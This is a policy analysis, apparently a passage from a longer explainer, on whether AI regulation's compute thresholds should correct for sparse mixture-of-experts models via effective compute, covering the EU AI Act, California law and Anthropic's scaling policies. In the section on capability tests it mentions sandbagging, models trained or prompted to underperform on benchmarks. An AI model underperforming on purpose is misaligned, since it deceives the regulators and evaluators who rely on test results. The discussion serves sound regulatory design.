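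In the EU, a model's legal status can depend on more than its operation count. The provider of a model above 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, and the European Commission advises such providers to submit details of the architecture and the number of parameters along with benchmark results. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The number of parameters is one of the criteria for this decision, so inactive experts could still be relevant even though the compute count excludes them. DeepSeek-V3 might have been a candidate for designation when it was new, but it would be a weak one now because the standard rises as the most advanced models improve.

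California's definition of a frontier model has no similar way to include models below 10²⁶ operations, so covering an efficient sparse model below that threshold would require changing the definition. Starting in 2027, the state's Department of Technology must advise legislators on redefining the law's scope, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill.

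## Whether thresholds should use effective compute

A fixed threshold on operations misses increasingly capable models as training methods improve. With a sparse multiplier of 6, a sparse model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP performs about as well as a dense model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only the dense model exceeds the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If regulators set the threshold to cover a certain level of capability, they have as much reason to examine the sparse model as the dense one.

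This argument is weaker if the threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models of the day. Suppose the largest developer trains a dense model with 10²⁶ FLOP and a smaller developer trains one with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fiftieth as much. If both switch to the same sparse design, both dense equivalents rise about sixfold, so the ratio between them stays about the same and a threshold on operations still separates the two models. Sparsity distorts the ranking by operations only when some developers gain more from it than others.

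The EU AI Act seems to have this second purpose, since it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation* that this set of models changes over time, because the Act would otherwise have named a date. But a model that can help with a serious cyberattack keeps that ability when better models appear, although defences may improve in the meantime.

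The case for a correction also depends on which models regulators had in mind when they chose the threshold. In an earlier version of the paper, Heim says a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP reflects a judgement that models like GPT-4 and Gemini should be covered. If GPT-4 was sparse, as was rumoured, the threshold already allows for some of the saving from sparsity. Suppose regulators had chosen 10²⁵ FLOP because of a sparse model with a multiplier of 6. In dense equivalents, their threshold would be 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the sparse run in the first example, also converted, would still be at a fifth of it. If regulators converted new sparse models but not the threshold, they would count the saving for those models but not for the model on which they had based the threshold.

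### Four possible responses

Regulators who still want to correct for sparsity could state the threshold in effective compute, lower it for all models, adjust the compute count for sparse models only, or rely on capability tests and on their own power to designate individual models.

| Response | Who supplies the multiplier | Reference model | Known before training? | How a developer could exploit it |
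|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in effective compute | The developer, with checks by the regulator | A dense model or training recipe named in the rule | Only as a forecast | Choose tests or a dense baseline that make the multiplier small |
| Lower threshold in operations | The regulator, once for all models | The models the regulator used to choose the new level | Yes | Make models sparser than the regulator assumed |
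| Adjustment for sparse models only | The regulator, in a published schedule | The dense models behind the schedule | Yes, from the planned design | Save operations in a way the schedule leaves out |
| Capability tests or designation | Nobody | None | No | Make the model underperform on the tests |

### A threshold in effective compute

In the FAQ of the 2024 article, Heim recommends against using effective compute in regulation for now, partly because it has to be tied to some measure of performance. Test loss may be a poor guide to real-world ability, and practical tests can show sudden jumps. For sparse models, the choice of measure can decide the legal result. The run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP reaches the EU threshold only if m is at least 5, and Tian and colleagues' sparse model had a multiplier above 7 on a programming test but clearly below 7 on a set of reasoning problems. A developer allowed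 to choose the test would pick one on which its model gained little from sparsity.

It is also unclear when to measure performance. Heim estimates that improvements after pretraining, such as fine-tuning and better prompting, can have the same effect as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, while using little compute. A model could be well below an effective-compute threshold when pretraining ends and above it a few weeks later.

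Heim also objects that an outside body would need access to the model, and perhaps to trade secrets, to check a company's effective compute figure. Publishing the figure could expose the company's progress. If it reported 2 × 10²⁴ operations and an effective compute of 1.2 × 10²⁵, competitors could divide the two and find a sixfold efficiency gain. Heim also worries that, because effective compute seems to combine compute and capability, officials would treat it as a complete measure of risk and do too little further testing.

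Two of the objections are weaker for sparsity than for other improvements. Heim and Koessler write that effective compute based on loss tracks risk only as well as training compute does. But if a sparse and a dense model use the same number of operations and the sparse one reaches a lower loss, its effective compute is higher while its training compute is the same. Heim and Koessler also point out that effective compute requires analyzing performance after training. A developer can estimate the sparse multiplier beforehand from small experiments, as Tian and colleagues did before they trained their larger pair of models. This is difficult because a full training run is so much larger than the experiments.

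To measure the multiplier directly, a regulator would need a dense model that performs as well as the sparse one. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, a dense run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 8.7 million chip-hours and cost $17 million at $2 per hour, six times as much as the sparse run. A dense run of 10²² FLOP would cost only about $14,000. The regulator could afford many comparisons at that size, but would then have to extrapolate the dense curve by a factor of more than 1,000 in compute.

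Heim and Koessler still call effective compute a highly promising metric for further research. In their provisional ratings, it tracks risk better than training compute does, but is harder to measure, easier to circumvent and harder for outsiders to verify. They suggest that a standard basket of benchmarks might one day make it the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. Such a basket would standardize the tests, but the rule would also have to specify a dense reference model, because the multiplier depends on both.

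### A lower threshold for every model

Dividing the EU threshold by 6 would apply the same assumed multiplier to every model. The new threshold, about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would cover the sparse model in the first example, but also a dense model with 70 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens, which takes 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The dense model has no efficiency gain from sparsity, yet its developer would take on the extra duties at about a fifth of the compute that the original threshold required.

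EU law already allows such a change. Article 51(3) of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as possible reasons. Heim considers the mention of hardware efficiency misplaced. Cheaper or faster chips let more companies reach a given number of operations, but don't change what a model trained with that number can do. Sparsity is a better reason for an amendment because it does change what such a model can do.

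Heim argues that efficiency gains set only an upper limit on how fast the threshold should fall, because society may learn to manage the risks of a given capability. A sixfold efficiency gain would then justify at most a sixfold cut, and possibly none. Heim and Koessler add that efficiency gains let startups and academic groups train more capable models. A lower threshold would bring many of them under the rules, which is a reason to raise it instead.

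Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and want it to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their framework for adjusting the threshold has three main aims: to cover the models with the most training compute, to stay valid until the next review, and to produce no more assessments than the regulator can carry out. Training compute for notable models grows four- to fivefold a year, so a threshold reviewed every six months would have to allow for roughly a doubling between reviews.

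They expect capabilities that first appear in the largest models to become available with less compute, but they treat lowering the threshold as a "last resort" because it could capture many older systems. If efficiency improved faster than training compute grew, regulators might have to lower it anyway. They suggest that the rule might then need another condition, such as a model's development date, to exclude old models. Even at a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, their projections of how many models would exceed it, for dates between August 2025 and August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide for planning a regulator's workload.

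This framework works well when sparsity spreads evenly among developers, because the largest runs still tend to produce the most advanced models. It works less well for a developer with unusually efficient methods, and a higher threshold makes this problem worse. Erben and colleagues argue that the threshold need not be lowered when smaller models pose systemic risks, because the Commission can individually designate models below it.

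They propose reviews twice a year that consider how many models the threshold captures, how much recent models have improved and the evidence for efficiency gains. That evidence is scarce because experiments at the scale of the largest models are prohibitively expensive. They ask whether the authorities could fund their own ablation studies, which compare models trained with and without a particular method. These studies could give regulators an estimate of the sparse multiplier that does not come from the companies they regulate.

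### An adjustment for sparse models only

A regulator could instead publish a schedule of multipliers. Using figures from Abnar and colleagues' formula, it might multiply training operations by 3 for a model that uses one expert in eight and by 6 for a model that uses one in 32. A run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then count as 6 × 10²⁴ with the first design and 1.2 × 10²⁵ with the second. The count for dense models would not change. Developers would know their multiplier before training because the design is fixed by then.

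The schedule would become complicated. Two models that both use one expert in 32 can have different multipliers if their experts differ in size. A schedule based only on the share of experts in use would give them the same multiplier, and developers could move to designs that save more compute than the schedule assumes. It would also need rules for other kinds of conditional computation, such as letting some tokens skip layers. A threshold on total parameters would be simpler but much cruder. Heim and Koessler note that a mixture-of-experts design can greatly change the number of parameters without necessarily making the model more capable or more dangerous.

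An adjustment would also make outside checks harder. Cloud companies can estimate a customer's training compute from the chips it rents and the time it uses them, without seeing the model. Those records don't show how many experts each token used. The EU's AI Office could ask the developer, since the Act requires technical documentation of a model's design, but it could no longer use the cloud company's records to check the final figure independently.

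The schedule could also be unfair, because it would correct for sparsity and ignore other efficient methods. In the 2026 experiments on openly published training recipes, better data alone gave a 12-fold efficiency gain, twice the multiplier assumed here. The schedule would remove the advantage a developer gained by saving operations through sparsity but leave intact any gained through better data. This might be acceptable if sparsity were the only gain regulators could calculate in advance, but it would encourage developers to focus on methods the schedule does not cover.

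### Capability tests and designation

Testing a model's capabilities directly avoids the need for the multiplier. A sparse and a dense model that can do the same things get the same result, however many operations each took to train. But the tests have to wait until there is a model to test, whereas a threshold on operations can trigger security measures before training starts.

Test results are also easier to manipulate than operation counts. Erben and colleagues warn that developers can train or prompt a model to do badly on a benchmark, which is called sandbagging. Even an honest developer may fail to find the prompt that brings out an ability, so a low score does not prove that the model lacks it. Using diverse benchmarks would reduce the problem, since a model would have to underperform on all of them.

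Heim and Koessler therefore recommend using training compute as an easy first filter, then testing the capabilities of models above the threshold to see which need stricter safeguards. The tests can identify harmless models that the filter flagged, but an efficient sparse model below the threshold is not tested, even if it is dangerous, unless a regulator brings it in.

Designation can fill that gap if the regulator knows which models to consider. Erben and colleagues suggest estimating a model's training compute from its benchmark scores to catch developers who under-report. The same calculation could find candidates for designation. If the comparison models are dense, it gives a rough dense-equivalent count, which would be too uncertain to decide a model's legal status but good enough to help officials choose which models to examine. This seems the most workable of the four responses at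 present, because an error in the multiplier would cause an unnecessary inquiry or a missed one, rather than change the legal status of every sparse model.

### Effective compute in company policies

AI companies have already used effective compute to decide when to test their models for dangerous capabilities. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to run these tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Heim and Koessler cite OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, also from 2023, as another policy that can use effective compute this way.

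Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute needed to train the model without any improvements in technique, and planned to track it through a measure of capability, such as loss on a test set. The policy combined the fourfold interval between checks with a sixfold safety buffer, so the tests were meant to give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at the level of real concern. A model just below the warning level at one check could exceed it by at most a factor of four at the next, which left a factor of about 1.5 before the level of concern.

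That margin shows why the company could not simply count operations. Suppose it had moved from a dense to a sparse design with m = 6 and also doubled its training operations. Effective compute would have risen twelvefold, twice the size of the buffer, but a fourfold trigger based on operations would not have required a test.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the factor of 4 but changed its role. Anthropic would first check whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had fully assessed. A model met this standard if, on automated tests in areas relevant to the risks, its effective compute was at least four times as high, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. The second condition used calendar time because Anthropic had no metric for those improvements, which is the same gap that Heim identified.

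In this version, a K-fold increase in effective compute means an improvement equal to that from training the baseline model with K times as much compute. The baseline is one of the company's own models, so savings from sparsity count only when the design changes. If the last assessed model was dense and took 10²⁴ FLOP to train, a sparse model with the same training compute and m = 6 would require a full assessment. If the company then trained the same sparse design with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the multiplier over a dense model would not apply, because both models would be sparse. Effective compute would increase threefold, and the new model would not need another full assessment.

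Anthropic also made a stricter commitment based on effective compute. If a model needed stronger security than was in place, Anthropic would not train another with equal or higher effective compute until that security was ready. But the policy described how to measure effective compute as an open research question. Anthropic planned to use a weighted set of data from fields such as coding and science, and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric.

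Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moves away from fixed safety levels towards published reports on the overall risk from its models. Effective compute reappears as "effective scaleup" in an example of what doubling the rate of AI progress would mean. If compute and efficiency each normally grow threefold a year, effective scaleup is 9-fold a year, and doubling the rate would make it 81-fold, or two years' progress in one. Because the measure is the product of compute and efficiency, the result is the same whichever of the two includes the saving from sparsity.

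A sixfold saving from a sudden switch to sparse models could look like an acceleration, but combined with normal growth it would give a 54-fold gain, short of the required 81-fold. The policy also requires that AI's contribution to research could plausibly explain much of the doubling, so a one-off gain found by human researchers would not be enough.

A developer can apply such measures more easily than a regulator because it already has most of the data. It has trained a series of models with known compute, can test them all on the same private data, and doesn't have to publish the results. Mistakes are also less serious. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, an estimate that was too high led to an unnecessary assessment, and if an estimate seemed too low, the official responsible for the policy could order an assessment anyway. The weakness is that the company chooses the measure and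 can change it, as Anthropic did between 2023 and 2025.

A regulator also has to compare companies. Suppose two developers train identical models. The first had a strong earlier model, so it records a threefold increase in effective compute. The second had a weaker one and records a fivefold increase. Under a fourfold trigger, only the second would have to run a full assessment. That is reasonable for an internal policy, since the second company has moved further beyond what it has already tested. A law that imposed different duties on developers of identical models would be much harder to defend. Regulators would therefore need to use the same reference model for all developers, and no company's internal scaling data can provide it.
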